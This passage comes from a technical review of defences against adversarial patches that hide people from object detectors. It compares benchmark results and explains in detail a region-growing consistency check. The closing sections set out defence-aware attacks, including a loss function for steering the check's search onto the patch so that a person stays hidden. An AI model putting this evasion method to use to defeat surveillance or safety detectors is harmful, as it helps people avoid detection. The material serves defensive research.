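On the 2019 patch, NAPGuard's overlap was three times NutNet's, but its AP was only two points higher. On the diffusion dog, NAPGuard's overlap was again much higher, but it recovered fewer than 3 points of AP, while NutNet recovered 10.

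Overlap penalises a defence equally for marking background and for marking part of a person, although the two mistakes affect the detector differently. Suppose a patch covers 1,600 pixels. A defence that marks exactly those pixels scores 100%. One that also marks 6,000 pixels of wall scores 1,600 / 7,600, or 21%, although it disables the patch just as completely. Painting over a wall rarely hides anyone. Painting over 6,000 pixels of someone's face or legs might hide them, but would get the same score.

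Missing a few patch pixels can matter more than marking too many. In a study of aerial image classification, Xu and colleagues found that the roughly 1% of patch pixels their network missed, especially along the border, could still affect the result. Detectors might be similarly sensitive.

Zheng and colleagues found that defences located large patches more accurately than small ones but recovered fewer people from behind them. A large patch hides more of the body, and even a perfect mask over the patch doesn't restore what it hid. Ranking cases by location accuracy would therefore make large patches look easy, even though they make people harder to detect.

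The way a defence fills the marked area made little difference. Black worked somewhat better than grey. Repainting the area helped only some defences, so the extra time it takes seems hard to justify. Patch shape mattered slightly for NAPGuard, which can mark only rectangles. Its AP was 78.54% with a square patch and between 74.09% and 77.36% with circular, dog-shaped and cartoon-shaped ones. NutNet scored between 81.94% and 83.42% on all four shapes.

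### Patches that the defence has never seen

Defences trained on example patches can fail almost completely on an unfamiliar one. Against the rectangular patch from *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, SAC left AP at 4.17%, far below the worst result in the main comparison, which evidently didn't include that patch. AP was 18.29% with Ad-YOLO and 52.21% with NAPGuard. The two defences not trained on patches did better, with 64.14% for NutNet and 59.04% for PAD.

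Zheng and colleagues then retrained SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard on their own dataset, holding out the cloak patch and the adversarial T-shirt for testing. The figures are AP in per cent.

| Defence | Cloak patch, before | Cloak patch, after | T-shirt, before | T-shirt, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4.17 | 71.29 | 34.27 | 64.47 |
| Ad-YOLO | 18.29 | 22.36 | 8.19 | 37.53 |
| NAPGuard | 52.21 | 73.16 | 50.21 | 70.89 |

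Training on a wider range of examples helped, even against patches outside the training set. The average improvement of 15.09 points across 21 combinations of defence and patch overstates the typical gain, because SAC's 67-point jump on the cloak patch makes up a fifth of the total. The median gain is about 8 points.

Retraining on APRICOT lowered Ad-YOLO's AP on the cloak patch to 14.43% and NAPGuard's to 43.85%. This may be because APRICOT is small and contains no hiding patches.

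Wu and colleagues had argued that natural-looking patches are hard to find because their fine detail resembles the surroundings more than that of garish patches does. In the same experiments, Zheng and colleagues found little difference in the amount of fine detail between the two kinds. They then used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far apart two sets of images are in the features that a standard network extracts. For patches made against Faster R-CNN, the 2019 patch and T-SEA were 57 apart, while each was between 149 and 155 from the two dog patches. A defence trained mostly on garish patches has therefore had few training examples that resemble the dog patches.

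Unfamiliarity seems to matter more than a natural look for getting past NAPGuard. The clothing texture made against YOLOv2 is garish, but it is unlike the 2019 patch and T-SEA (FID of 142 or more to each), and it got past NAPGuard better than the diffusion dog did. With NAPGuard, YOLOv2's AP was 47.48% for the texture, 55.92% for the dog and 72.87% for T-SEA.

Natural-looking patches also leave less AP for a defence to recover. With the two dog patches and no defence, AP was already above 70%, and the average on clean images was about 93%, so a defence could gain roughly 20 points at most. NutNet gained 10 points on the diffusion dog, which is about half of the possible gain, though much less than the 38 points it recovered on the 2019 patch.

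### Printed patches

Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 of the patches and photographed them with an iPhone 16 Pro, in 540 frames with different distances, angles and light levels. The attacks weakened with distance, and AP without a defence rose from about 60% at close range to 85% at 9 metres. The defences did worst when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera, where AP was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. They did better in brighter light.

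Defences that did well on image files mostly did well here too, but PAD fell behind many others because it often mistook people for patches. PAD had the same problem in the APEX tests. Its high digital ranking is therefore a poor guide to how it would perform with a real camera.

### DisPatch against its rivals

The benchmark doesn't include DisPatch, so the only comparison comes from Ma and colleagues, who developed DisPatch. They tested it on the INRIA photographs with three detectors (YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and DETR) and three hiding attacks (the 2019 patch, a GAN patch and the 2022 clothing texture). Average AP under attack was 68.6% with no defence, 70.1% with SAC, 81.2% with NutNet, 83.4% with Jedi, 87.2% with PAD and 89.3% with DisPatch.

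DisPatch came first in seven of the nine combinations, but its average lead over PAD was only 2.1 points. PAD had higher average recall, a measure of how many people the detector finds, at 68.1% against 66.7%. Against clothing texture, Jedi beat DisPatch on YOLOv3, and PAD beat it by 7 points on Faster R-CNN.

These figures don't fit well with the benchmark, where NutNet finished almost 18 points ahead of Jedi rather than 2 points behind it. The attacks in Ma and colleagues' test were also much weaker. Undefended detectors kept more than twice the AP they had in the benchmark, which leaves less room for defences to differ. Their test also left out NAPGuard, Ad-YOLO and DIFFender, so it can't show whether DisPatch is better than NAPGuard, one of the three strongest defences in the benchmark.

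In Ma and colleagues' physical test, a person wore a printed version of the 2019 patch, 12 inches square, and the researchers selected 600 video frames. The table gives the attack's success rate against YOLOv3, in per cent.

| Defence | Indoors | Outdoors, sunlit | Outdoors, in shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 80 | 100 |
| NutNet | 24 | 23 | 27 |
| PAD | 39 | 40 | 21 |
| DisPatch | 20 | 17 | 26 |

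The detection threshold was 0.9, even higher than in the T-shirt tests. At an ordinary, lower threshold, all of these rates would be the same or lower, and the differences between defences might change. With Faster R-CNN, the attack's success rate was 36% to 43% with no defence and at most 9% with DisPatch.

DisPatch takes 0.32 seconds per image on an Nvidia A100, a powerful data-centre GPU, more than four times as long as NutNet took in the benchmark. Ma and colleagues consider that too slow for self-driving cars and recommend DisPatch for recorded footage, for example when investigators are searching for a suspect whom the detector keeps missing.

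## How does the local-versus-global consistency check work?

The consistency check of Liang and colleagues runs one detector on a small part of an image, then on larger and larger parts, and compares the results. If the detector finds a person in one part, it should still find that person in a larger part that contains the first. If it doesn't, something in the added area has suppressed the detection, and the check raises an alarm.

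Liang and colleagues call this principle content semantics consistency. A hiding patch violates it because the patch works only when it is in the picture. The head and legs of someone holding a patch look like anyone else's, so a part of the image that shows them without the patch should produce an ordinary detection, while the full image, which contains the patch, produces none.

Comparing parts of an image to expose an attack is an older idea. Xiao (2018), in *Characterize Adversarial Examples*, applied it to segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel. The attacks altered the image's pixels and had less effect when the model processed separately chosen pieces of the image, so the labels of overlapping pieces agreed much less in attacked images than in clean ones. This method shows only whether two pieces agree. In the check by Liang and colleagues, each region contains the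 previous one, so comparing them can show that a detection was lost when content was added.

### Which changes count as an attack

With one person in view, there are four possible results when a region grows.

| Smaller region | Larger region | Verdict | Usual reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| no person | no person | allowed | background, or too little of the body |
| no person | person | allowed | more of the body is now visible |
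| person | person | allowed | the person is still there |
| person | no person | alarm | the added part suppresses the detection |

The second row describes a normal event. A detector given only a sleeve will usually report nothing, and it should report a person once the head and shoulders are visible. If the check treated every change as suspicious, it would raise an alarm on nearly every clean photograph of a person.

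The rule can be written as a condition on the detector's scores. Let s(R) be the highest "person" score that the detector gives in region R, and t the detection threshold. For any region R that lies inside a larger region R′:

if s(R) ≥ t, then s(R′) ≥ t

The score may fall as the region grows, as long as it stays above the threshold. A drop from 0.9 to 0.6 is acceptable at a threshold of 0.5.

The rule works in only one direction, so it suits attacks that hide objects. A patch that creates a false person changes the detector's output from "no person" to "person", as in the second row. Detecting that kind of attack would need a different test.

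### How the 2021 algorithm grows a region

The check needs a region that shows enough of the person and leaves out the patch, but the defender doesn't know where either of them is. Trying every region would take far too long. If software divides an image into 19 by 19 blocks, the blocks can form 36,100 different rectangles, and even at 20 milliseconds per run a detector would need about 12 minutes to process them all. The 2021 preprint therefore starts from one block and follows a single path outwards:

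1. Divide the image into 361 blocks, 19 across and 19 down.
2. Choose as the seed the block with the highest probability of "person".
3. Add neighbouring blocks, preferring those with a high probability of "person", until the gain passes 5%. Then run the detector on the region.
4. If the detector finds no person, repeat step 3.
5. Once the detector has found a person, keep growing in the same way but prefer blocks with high entropy.
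6. Stop and raise an alarm if a later run loses the person. Stop without an alarm if the region fills the whole image and no run has lost anyone.

The blocks are small enough to separate a patch from most of its surroundings. In an image 416 pixels square, each block is about 22 pixels wide, so a patch 48 pixels square touches between 9 and 16 of the 361 blocks. The 19-by-19 grid probably comes from YOLOv2, which divides an image 608 pixels square into 19 by 19 cells, each 32 pixels wide. Each block then probably corresponds to one cell, for which the detector already computes class probabilities.

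The choice of seed works on YOLOv2 because a patch that lowers objectness can leave the probability of "person" high. The low objectness removes the person from the final list of boxes, but the high class probability in the detector's raw output still shows roughly where the person is.

Recent YOLO models have only a class score, so a patch that hides an object has to lower the same score the check would use to find its seed. The object usually still leaves some trace, though. In *Fight Fire with Fire*, a later paper from the same research group, Feng, Li and colleagues found that the boxes around a hidden object fall below the detection threshold but keep a measurable score. For another defence, Feng and colleagues treated boxes scoring above 0.05 on YOLO detectors as possible hidden objects. A version of the consistency check for newer models could look for its seed among such boxes, although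 a strong patch might leave scores too low to stand out from the background.

The preferences in steps 3 and 5 serve different purposes. At first, the algorithm moves towards blocks that look like parts of a person in order to find one. After that, it moves towards high-entropy blocks to reach the patch as quickly as possible, because patches tend to have high entropy and only the patch can produce an inconsistency.

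Running the detector only after a gain of 5% saves time, because running it after every added block could take up to 361 runs per image. The saving matters most on clean images, where no alarm ends the search early and the region grows until it covers the whole image. These images are the slowest to check, and they make up most of a security camera's frames.

The region is rarely a rectangle, but a detector takes a rectangular image as input, so the pixels outside the region have to be replaced with something neutral. The detector then processes images unlike those in its training data, with ragged edges and large blank areas.

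### A worked example

Suppose a man holds a patch in front of his chest, and the detection threshold is 0.5. The scores below are invented.

| Run | What the region contains | Highest "person" score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | part of the face | 0.12 | no person |
| 2 | head and shoulders | 0.61 | person |
| 3 | head, shoulders and one arm | 0.74 | person |
| 4 | the same, plus most of the patch | 0.38 | no person: alarm |

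The algorithm allows the change from run 1 to run 2, which also switches the growth from high person probability to high entropy. In run 3, the score rises because more of the body is visible. In run 4, the patch enters, the score drops below the threshold, and the algorithm stops without processing the rest of the image.

Without the patch, the score in run 4 might have been 0.85, and the region would have kept growing until it filled the image. The score would still have changed from run to run, but it wouldn't have fallen below the threshold.

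Whether the check raises an alarm depends on the threshold. At 0.25, the same four scores would correctly produce no alarm, because 0.38 would still count as a person and the patch would have failed to hide anyone. At 0.8, none of the runs would detect the man, so the check would raise no alarm and he would stay hidden.

The run that triggers the alarm also helps locate the person and the patch. In the example, the box from run 3 shows where the man is, and the blocks added in run 4 probably contain at least part of the patch. An operator could use the last successful box to direct a guard, but only roughly, because the box fits only the part of the body visible at that stage.

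### Why the rule needs no description of the patch

Signature methods locate patches by traits such as entropy, but this check uses entropy only to set the order in which blocks join the region. It uses the detector's results to decide whether to raise an alarm, so a high-entropy bush causes an alarm only if a person disappears when the bush is added.

For an image with one person, the algorithm can catch the attack without relying on entropy. The last possible region is the whole image, and if the patch works, the detector finds nobody there. If any earlier region produced a detection, the result must have changed from "person" to "no person", whatever path the region took. A patch with little entropy, such as one that resembles a plain picture, only delays the alarm.

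By this argument, the check catches a successful hiding attack on a single person if at least one region along the path produces a detection. This condition is the same whatever the patch's colours, shape, size or texture. The check needs no example patches or training set, whereas defences such as SAC and NAPGuard can fail on a patch unlike those they were trained on. It also leaves the detector unchanged, but the defender needs access to the detector's raw output, because step 2 uses probabilities for boxes that the detector normally discards.

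The same reasoning applies to a patch that isn't on the person. A patch on a nearby wall leaves the whole body uncovered, so the person is easier to find in a region without the patch.

The rewritten 2025 journal version keeps the 2021 preprint's principle that attacked objects appear locally but disappear globally, while ordinary objects remain present throughout. The larger change is in how entropy is used. In 2021 it only helped steer the growing region, but in 2025 it is also used in the separate signature-based method.

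### Several people in the picture

When there are several people, the check raises an alarm if the number detected falls as the region grows. For example, finding two people in a region but only one after it has grown triggers the alarm, even though one person is still detected, because the larger region should contain at least as many people.

A count is easy to compare, but it can miss a substitution. For example, a region might show Anna's head and shoulders, so the count is one. When the next blocks add Anna's patch and most of Ben, who is standing beside her, the detector stops detecting Anna and starts detecting Ben, so the count is still one.

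Comparing positions as well would solve this, but intersection over union, the usual measure of overlap, would be a poor choice. If Anna's full box is 100 pixels wide and 300 high, and the box around her head and shoulders is 100 by 90, their intersection over union is 9,000 / 30,000, or 0.3. A test that requires 0.5 would count her as lost, even though the detector had found the rest of her. A better test is whether the larger box covers most of the smaller one, as it does here.

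The order of growth also matters more with several people than with one. After the detector finds Ben, the region starts growing towards high-entropy areas, and it may reach Anna's patch before the detector has found Anna in any region. The count then goes from zero to one and never falls, so the check has no drop to detect. Growing a separate region around each place with a high probability of "person" would make this less likely, but would require more detector runs.

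The count can also fall without any attack. A region that shows someone's head and feet but not the torso may produce two boxes, which become one when the torso is added. Two people standing close together may have separate boxes while only parts of them are visible. As their boxes grow, they overlap more, and duplicate removal may delete one.

### A person in part of the image, a dog in the whole

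Some patches change an object's label instead of removing its box. Feng and colleagues show an example in which an attack called UPC makes the detector label a person as a dog.

The consistency check can also cover patches that change an object's label, by comparing classes as well as presence. If the detector finds a person in part of the image and a dog in the same place in the whole image, the two results contradict each other. Adding more of the image should make a correct label less likely to change, so a different label suggests an attack. The rule is the same whether the new label is "dog", "teddy bear" or anything else.

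A strict rule against all label changes would probably cause false alarms on clean images. A detector could easily mistake a small region showing only a coat's fur collar for a dog, then correct the label to "person" when the wearer's face came into view. A system that guards against hidden people should therefore forbid changes from "person" to another class but allow changes to "person". A system that has to recognise every class, such as one in a car, would face a harder choice, because a change from "dog" to "person" could be either a corrected mistake or an attack on the dog's label.

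### Why not count faces?

A simpler check could count the faces in the picture with a separate program and raise an alarm if there were more faces than detected people. The face of someone holding a patch at chest height is often in plain view, and the check would run only two models, once each.

Liang and colleagues considered this comparison and rejected it. It works only if the camera can see the face. An intruder who wears a mask, looks down or walks away from the camera with a patch on the back adds nothing to the count. The check also needs a second model, which could make mistakes or be attacked with a second patch. And it applies only to people, while an attacker may want to hide a car or a stop sign.

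Region growing avoids these limits by using whatever part of the object the detector itself can recognise, whether that is a face, a pair of legs, the back of a head or the rear half of a car. However, it has to run the detector many times on each image.

### What has to be true for the check to work

The first assumption is that the detector can recognise the uncovered part of a person without the rest. This is plausible for a square patch on an upright pedestrian, since YOLOv2 still found most people behind a patch of random noise. The check demands more of the detector, however, because a growing region may contain only a head and one shoulder, while YOLOv2 in that experiment could use the whole scene around the noise. The detector also has less to work with when people are far away, crouching or half hidden behind a car, or when they wear an adversarial garment, which covers much more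 of the body than a piece of cardboard does.

The algorithm also has to reach a recognisable part of the person before it reaches the patch. Patch pixels often contribute strongly to the probability of "person", so the seed, the most person-like block in the image, could be on the patch itself. Every region would then contain some of the patch from the start. A few patch blocks might be too little to hide the person, and the detector would then find the person and later lose them as usual. If they were enough, the detector would never find the person, and the check would not flag the patch. Repeating the search from a second seed far from the first could reduce this risk.

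The other main assumption is that, on clean images, a detector that finds a person in a small region will still find that person as the region grows. Nothing in a detector's design guarantees this. Detectors are trained to predict correct boxes on whole photographs, so the condition s(R′) ≥ t has to emerge as a by-product of that training. It should hold most of the time, because seeing more of the body gives the detector more evidence and the surrounding scene usually helps.

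Most false alarms come from people whom the detector barely recognises. Suppose a distant pedestrian scores 0.52 in one region and 0.49 in the next. If the threshold is 0.5, the check raises an alarm even though the score has hardly changed. Ordinary background can cause such a change without any patch, because each added block slightly alters the features from which the detector computes its scores.

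Each additional run of the detector is another chance for such an error. If each step had a 0.1% chance of losing a person by accident, and the errors were independent, an image that needed 20 steps would have a false alarm rate of 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. Successive regions are nearly identical, so the errors are probably not independent and the true rate could be lower. Running the detector less often still reduces false alarms as well as saving time.

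A defender could also leave a margin between the thresholds for finding and losing a person. The check might require a score of at least 0.6 to record a person as found, and a score below 0.4 to record that person as lost. The pedestrian who scored 0.52 and 0.49 would then cause no alarm, while the man in the worked example, whose score fell from 0.74 to 0.38, still would. But the check would miss some patches, such as one that lowered the man's score from 0.74 to 0.45, which would hide him at the usual detection threshold of 0.5.

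Comparing each region only with the whole image would remove another source of error. With scores of 0.55, 0.47 and 0.90, where the last is for the whole image, the step-by-step rule raises an alarm at the second region even though the detector finds the person in the whole image. The whole-image comparison would not raise that alarm. It would have to process the whole image before giving any verdict, but a camera system normally does that anyway. It would also ignore a person who was lost in the middle of the sequence, which is harmless if the aim is to find hidden people, because someone the detector finds in the whole image isn't hidden.

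## How well did the consistency check do in tests?

Liang and colleagues reported in a 2021 preprint that the consistency check caught 95 of 100 patched images and raised no alarm on 100 clean ones. It took about 1.5 seconds per image. These are good results, but the samples were small, and 100 clean images give little information about how often the check would raise false alarms on a live camera.

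### The 2021 results

Half of the patched images contained ordinary hiding patches. The other half contained patches that the team had altered to get past the preprint's signature-based defence, so these images test whether the check still works when the signature is gone. Another 20 images, taken from Xu and colleagues' own material, showed people wearing their adversarial T-shirt.

| Images | Number | Alarms | True alarm rate that fits the result |
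|---|---|---|---|
| Original patches | 50 | 48 | 87% to 99% |
| Altered patches | 50 | 47 | 84% to 98% |
| Adversarial T-shirt | 20 | 20 | at least 86% |
| Clean | 100 | 0 | at most 3% |

The last column gives the range of rates the check might have on an unlimited number of similar images, calculated from the counts at the 95% confidence level. For the two groups of pasted patches together, 95 out of 100 is consistent with a true rate between about 89% and 98%.

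The check missed two original patches and three altered ones, so there is no sign that removing the signature helped the attacker. The test could have missed a moderate effect, though. If the true detection rate for altered patches were only 85%, the check would still catch at least 47 out of 50 about one time in twenty. But the check doesn't depend on the signature, since it caught nearly all of the patches designed to lack it.

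The intervals account for the choice of photographs but not the choice of patches. The fifty photographs are a fair sample of people and backgrounds, but the patterns pasted onto them are too similar to represent the range of patches an attacker might use. We can't tell from these counts whether the check would do better or worse against the natural-looking patches and camouflage clothing of later years.

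The T-shirt images are more informative than their number suggests, because another team made the shirt with a different method and the check had no information about it. The team photographed the shirt on real people, 10 times indoors and 10 times outdoors, and the check flagged all 20 images. But the figure of at least 86% is valid only if the images are independent, and they are not, because they all show one design and come from one team. Researchers also tend to publish pictures in which their attack works well and the wearer is in clear view. A clear view would make it easier for the check to recognise a head or a pair of legs, so the true rate on security footage could be lower.

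The check is needed only in frames where a patch hides the person from the detector. The T-shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 57% of filmed frames. If the check caught 95% of those, the wearer would escape both the detector and the check in about 3% of frames. This assumes that the check catches filmed cloth as often as pasted patches, which nobody has measured on a large sample.

Liang and colleagues also showed one example each of the check working in three other settings: a person hidden from Faster R-CNN, the label-changing attack UPC, and an image classifier. A classifier gives the whole picture one label, so the check compares labels instead of counting boxes.

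These examples show that the idea can be carried over to other models, but one success is almost no evidence of how often the method works. The preprint does not give the number of tries behind each example, so even a method that worked only 5% of the time could have produced them. The check also needs some adaptation for each kind of model. For instance, Faster R-CNN has no grid of class probabilities like the one used to choose the starting block in YOLOv2.

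### What no false alarms in 100 images means

If the check raised false alarms on 3% of clean images, it would have about a 5% chance of raising none in a test of 100. At a rate of 1%, the chance would be 37%. The test therefore makes a rate much above 3% unlikely, but it is too small to distinguish 1% from 0.1% or zero.

A system that checks one frame from a security camera every 1.5 seconds makes 2,400 checks an hour, so a 1% false alarm rate would mean 24 false alarms an hour. At a site with 30 cameras, a guard would get one every five seconds on average. A rate of 0.1% would still mean about 58 a day from each camera.

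Real attacks would be very rare by comparison. Suppose an intruder with a patch appears on one camera for ten seconds once a month. The check would have about six chances to catch that person. At a 1% rate, it would also raise about 17,000 false alarms on that camera in the same month. Attacks were far more common in the test set, where they made up half of the pasted-patch and clean images.

At one check every 1.5 seconds, a single camera produces 57,600 images a day, so keeping false alarms down to one a day allows only one error in 57,600 clean images. Showing that the check meets this standard would take about 173,000 clean images, or three days of footage, without a false alarm. The 100 clean images in the preprint correspond to two and a half minutes of footage.

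Three days from one camera would still be a narrow test, because every frame has the same background and lighting. Errors probably depend on the scene. In an empty car park at night, there is nobody for the detector to lose track of, so the check could raise an alarm only if the detector first mistook part of the background for a person. A station entrance is harder because some people are half hidden behind others, and some are so far away that their scores fluctuate around the detection threshold. A useful test would report the false alarm rate for each kind of scene, since an average over many quiet cameras would hide the few that produce most of the false alarms.

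If false alarms were independent and occurred in 1% of checks, requiring two alarms in a row would reduce them from 576 a day to about six. In practice, the same half-visible pedestrian might cause an alarm in several successive frames, so the real reduction would be smaller. The rule would also lose some true detections, mainly of people in view for only a few seconds.

Research on patch defences in general has neglected false alarms. *False Positives Matter*, by Wang, Zhong and colleagues, argues that defences which clean up the image don't account for regions they wrongly treat as patches, and that these errors severely reduce the image's usefulness. The consistency check has an advantage here because it leaves the original picture unchanged, so a false alarm takes up a guard's attention but doesn't hide anyone in the image.

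### Can it keep up with live video?

The consistency check takes 1.52 seconds, during which a camera recording 25 frames a second produces 38 frames. The signature-based method in the same preprint takes 0.085 seconds. Judging by times measured on other hardware, the consistency check is much slower than NutNet or SAC and faster than Jedi or PAD.

To cope with this, Liang and colleagues suggest checking only a sample of the frames and running several checks in parallel. Sampling suits a security camera well. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second needs about seven seconds to cross a view 10 metres wide, long enough for four or five checks. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so checking all 38 would add little.

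How much repeating the check helps depends on why it misses someone. If each check independently missed a person 5% of the time, four checks in a row would all miss that person about once in 160,000 times. But some causes, such as an adversarial garment, last for the whole encounter, and all four checks would then fail for the same reason. Measuring how often that happens would require tests on complete video sequences that count people instead of images.

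Checking every frame in parallel would require running 38 checks at once for each camera, and each result would still arrive 1.5 seconds after its frame. A guard would hardly notice the delay, because an intruder would move about two metres in that time. A car at 50 km/h would travel 21 metres, which makes the 2021 version too slow for emergency braking.

Speeding up a single check is harder than running many at once, because the algorithm uses the result of each detector run to choose where to grow the region next. It could save time by running the detector on several possible next regions together and discarding the unneeded results, but this would take more computing power. A faster GPU would also help, as the 1.52-second figure dates from 2021.

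Another option is to grow the region in larger steps, so that the detector runs less often, but the check may then miss a patch. If one step adds both the person's shoulders and the patch, the detector may find nobody before or after that step, so the check has no lost detection to flag. Smaller steps make this less likely, but they take more time and probably cause more false alarms. The best step size has to be found by testing, and it probably depends on how large people appear in the picture.

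A system could also combine the two methods, as Liang and colleagues recommend. The signature-based method could examine nearly half of the frames, and the consistency check could examine one frame every 1.5 seconds to look for patches without the signature. The signature-based method shouldn't be used to select frames for the consistency check, because a patch without the signature would then escape both. Running the methods separately avoids this, but their false alarms add up.

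### The journal version and independent tests

The rewritten version, by Li, Feng, Huang and Liang, appeared in 2025 in *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing*. According to its abstract, both methods detected attacks effectively in digital and physical experiments, and the consistency check can detect unknown kinds of patch. The abstract gives no detection rates, false alarm rates or sample sizes. The counts and the time of 1.52 seconds come from the 2021 preprint, so they can't be assumed to apply to the 2025 version.

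The abstract describes only the signature-based method as capable of real-time detection, which suggests that the consistency check still can't keep up with live video.

No independent team appears to have published a test of the check. The 2025 benchmark by Zheng and colleagues did not include it. Feng and colleagues later proposed a different defence, based on patches that the defender adds to the image, but they belong to the same research group, so their work would not count as independent confirmation.

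The benchmark's measures are also poorly suited to the check. The main one, average precision after a defence has acted, depends on corrected boxes, and a defence that only raises an alarm returns none. A fair comparison would have to count alarms. For each defence, researchers could measure the share of attacked people for whom the system produces either a correct box or an alarm, along with the false alarm rate on clean images. Defences that cover or repaint a patch could raise an alarm whenever a person appears in the cleaned image but not in the original.

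Computing time would not prevent such a test. At the 2021 speed, running the check on all 94,000 images in the benchmark would take about 40 hours on one machine. PAD, which the benchmark did include, would take more than a month at its measured 30 seconds per image. Adapting the check to the eleven detectors would be the larger task.

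## Can an attacker who knows the defence get past it?

Researchers who optimised patches with knowledge of a defence have beaten many of the defences they tried, including two trained to resist such attacks. The consistency check should be harder to beat, because an attacker can't change anything outside the patch. But in 2021 Liang and colleagues did not test the check against a patch made to beat it, and such a patch could exploit weaknesses in the check's search procedure.

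Feng and colleagues assume that the attacker can study a defence and optimise a patch against it, while the defender knows only one kind of attack in advance. They conclude that a defence has to withstand both unfamiliar patches and patches designed to beat it.

### Removing the signature

Liang and colleagues tried to beat their own signature-based method, which greys out the pixels that contribute most to the "person" prediction. The method had previously handled 96 of 100 images correctly. They then altered patches to contribute less to the prediction while still hiding the wearer, and 28 of the 50 altered patches got past the method. With a sample of 50, the true share that gets through could be from about 41% to 70%. An attacker could do better by making many patches, testing each one against a copy of the defence and using only the best.

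The consistency check caught 47 of 50 altered patches. If the signature-based method was tested on the same 50, the consistency check caught at least 25 of the 28 that got past that method.

The signature-based method in the 2025 journal version flags a patch only if it has both high entropy and a high Guided Grad-CAM score, so an attacker needs to remove only one of these to evade it. The altered patches from 2021 had already lowered a closely related score.

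A small experiment on a different defence shows how simple an attacker's changes can be. In *Constraining the Attack Space of Machine Learning Models with Distribution Clamping Preprocessing*, Feng, Jha and Prakash (2022) protected Faster R-CNN with software that follows three rules. It blacks out rectangular areas full of fine detail, blacks out pixels surrounded by many saturated colours, and replaces rare colours with the nearest common one. On images from a driving simulator, ordinary patches lowered the detector's average precision (AP), averaged over all classes, from 44.67% to 19.33%. With the three rules, AP stayed at 44.33%.

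They then tried two defence-aware attacks. The first, which they credit to a separate evaluation team, used a greyscale patch with a white cross through the middle. The patch had no saturated colours, and the cross presumably broke it into pieces too small for the rule about rectangles. This attack lowered AP to 38.00%. Their own attack, which kept the patch's colours within the permitted limits, lowered AP only to 43.33%. A team that tests only its own attacks can therefore overestimate its defence. The patches in this experiment mostly created false boxes and barely changed the share of objects missed, so the results provide little evidence about hiding attacks.

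### Fooling the network that finds the patch

Segment and Complete (SAC) uses a U-Net to mark patch pixels. Liu and colleagues expected attackers to target the U-Net, so they added a shape-completion step, which is certain to cover the whole patch if the U-Net's mask is close enough to the true one. An attacker therefore has to make the mask worse than that. If the U-Net marks nothing on a patch 100 pixels square, the mask is wrong on all 10,000 pixels, no square qualifies for completion, and SAC treats the image as clean.

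An attacker can optimise a patch against both the detector and the U-Net, because both are neural networks. Software can calculate how each patch pixel affects the two networks, then change the patch to lower the detector's scores and the U-Net's response together.

A later version of Feng, Jha and Prakash's paper on out-of-distribution smoothing reports an attack on SAC and PatchZero that takes the defences into account, using patches 100 pixels square. The attack cut average precision (AP) from 53.6% to 6.2% for SAC on COCO, and from 68.9% to 7.0% for PatchZero on PASCAL VOC. In the defences' own papers, undefended detectors scored 14.4% and 10.9% under attack. The set-ups differ, but the defences evidently gave little protection here.

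Both defences had trained on defence-aware patches, but such training prepares a network only for attacks its developers can generate. A later attacker may use more optimisation steps or a different loss.

In their 2025 benchmark, Zheng and colleagues also ran defence-aware attacks on nine defences. For five, they reused the attacks from the defences' own papers, and they designed their own for the other four.

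| Defence | Defence-aware attack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | from its own paper | easily beaten |
| Ad-YOLO, NAPGuard | patch also lowers the defence network's output | weakened |
| LGS | smoother patch | beaten more easily than Jedi or Zmask |
| NutNet | from its own paper | weakened more than DIFFender |
| DIFFender | from its own paper | weakened less than NutNet |
| PAD | patch blends in with its surroundings | largely unaffected |
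| Jedi, Zmask | from their own papers | held up |

Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's result partly to its use of the Segment Anything Model, which makes it hard to compute how a change in the patch affects the defence. They give a similar reason for DIFFender, whose diffusion model adds randomness. Attackers may find a way around this difficulty, as they already have for defences that use simple filters. They run the real filter on the image but calculate changes to the patch as if the filter did nothing. Feng, Jha and Prakash, who describe this workaround, consider the right way to test more complex defences an open question.

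The explanation for Jedi and Zmask is that an attacker who removes the trait they look for also weakens the patch, but the evidence is mixed for Jedi's trait, entropy. In the APEX tests, the natural-looking flower patches were stronger than the 2019 patch, yet Jedi rarely located them. It still recovered a good deal of AP, but a patch can evidently be strong without the entropy pattern Jedi needs to locate it.

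Another reason for caution is that the attacks were reused from the defences' own papers, and developers have little incentive to find an attack that breaks their own defence. Jedi and Zmask therefore "held up" only against attacks their developers had thought of. They also had a low starting point, since both were among the weakest defences in the main comparison.

### Why the consistency check should be harder to beat

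According to the abstract of the 2025 journal version, the consistency check makes defence-aware attacks "almost impossible". The abstract gives no figures for this claim, but an argument for it follows from the rule itself:

1. Take a region of the image that shows enough of the person for the detector to find them, and none of the patch.
2. The detector's result for this region depends only on the pixels inside it, so no change to the patch can affect that result.
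3. To hide the person, the patch must make the detector miss them in the whole image.
4. The region grows until it fills the whole image. Somewhere on the way, the result must change from "person" to "no person", and the check raises an alarm.

The attacker therefore can't both hide the person and satisfy the rule. Knowing the detector's weights and the exact algorithm doesn't help, because the attacker can use that knowledge only to choose the pixels inside the patch. SAC lacks this protection because its U-Net has to examine the patch, which can be designed to mislead it.

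Liang and colleagues state two conditions for the check to work. The patch must not be too large, and the detector must recognise the object from part of it. The argument also depends on the search reaching a suitable clean region.

If all of these conditions hold for one person, the argument is a proof, but in practice the conditions vary from image to image. The only demonstrated failures are the five attacks out of 100 that the check missed in 2021, and those patches weren't designed to beat it. The weaknesses described below follow from how the algorithm and the detectors work, and no published test appears to have measured them on the check.

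### Steering the search towards the patch

The 2021 algorithm decides where to look based on the picture, which includes the patch. The search may start on the patch by accident, and an attacker who knows the defence could make this more likely by adding a term to the loss that raises the probability of "person" on the patch. If the search started there, every region it tested would contain some of the patch.

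The attacker would also need to stop the detector from finding the person in any of these regions. A suitable loss could be

L = s(whole image) + λ × (highest s(R) among the regions R that the algorithm tests)

Here s is the highest "person" score, as before, and λ sets how much the smaller regions matter. The patch would then have to hide the person in partial views as well as in the whole image. This is harder than ordinary hiding, but the attacker can optimise the patch with the usual tools. The choice of regions has no useful gradient, so the attacker can run the algorithm to see which regions it picks, hold them fixed while improving the patch for a few rounds, and then repeat.

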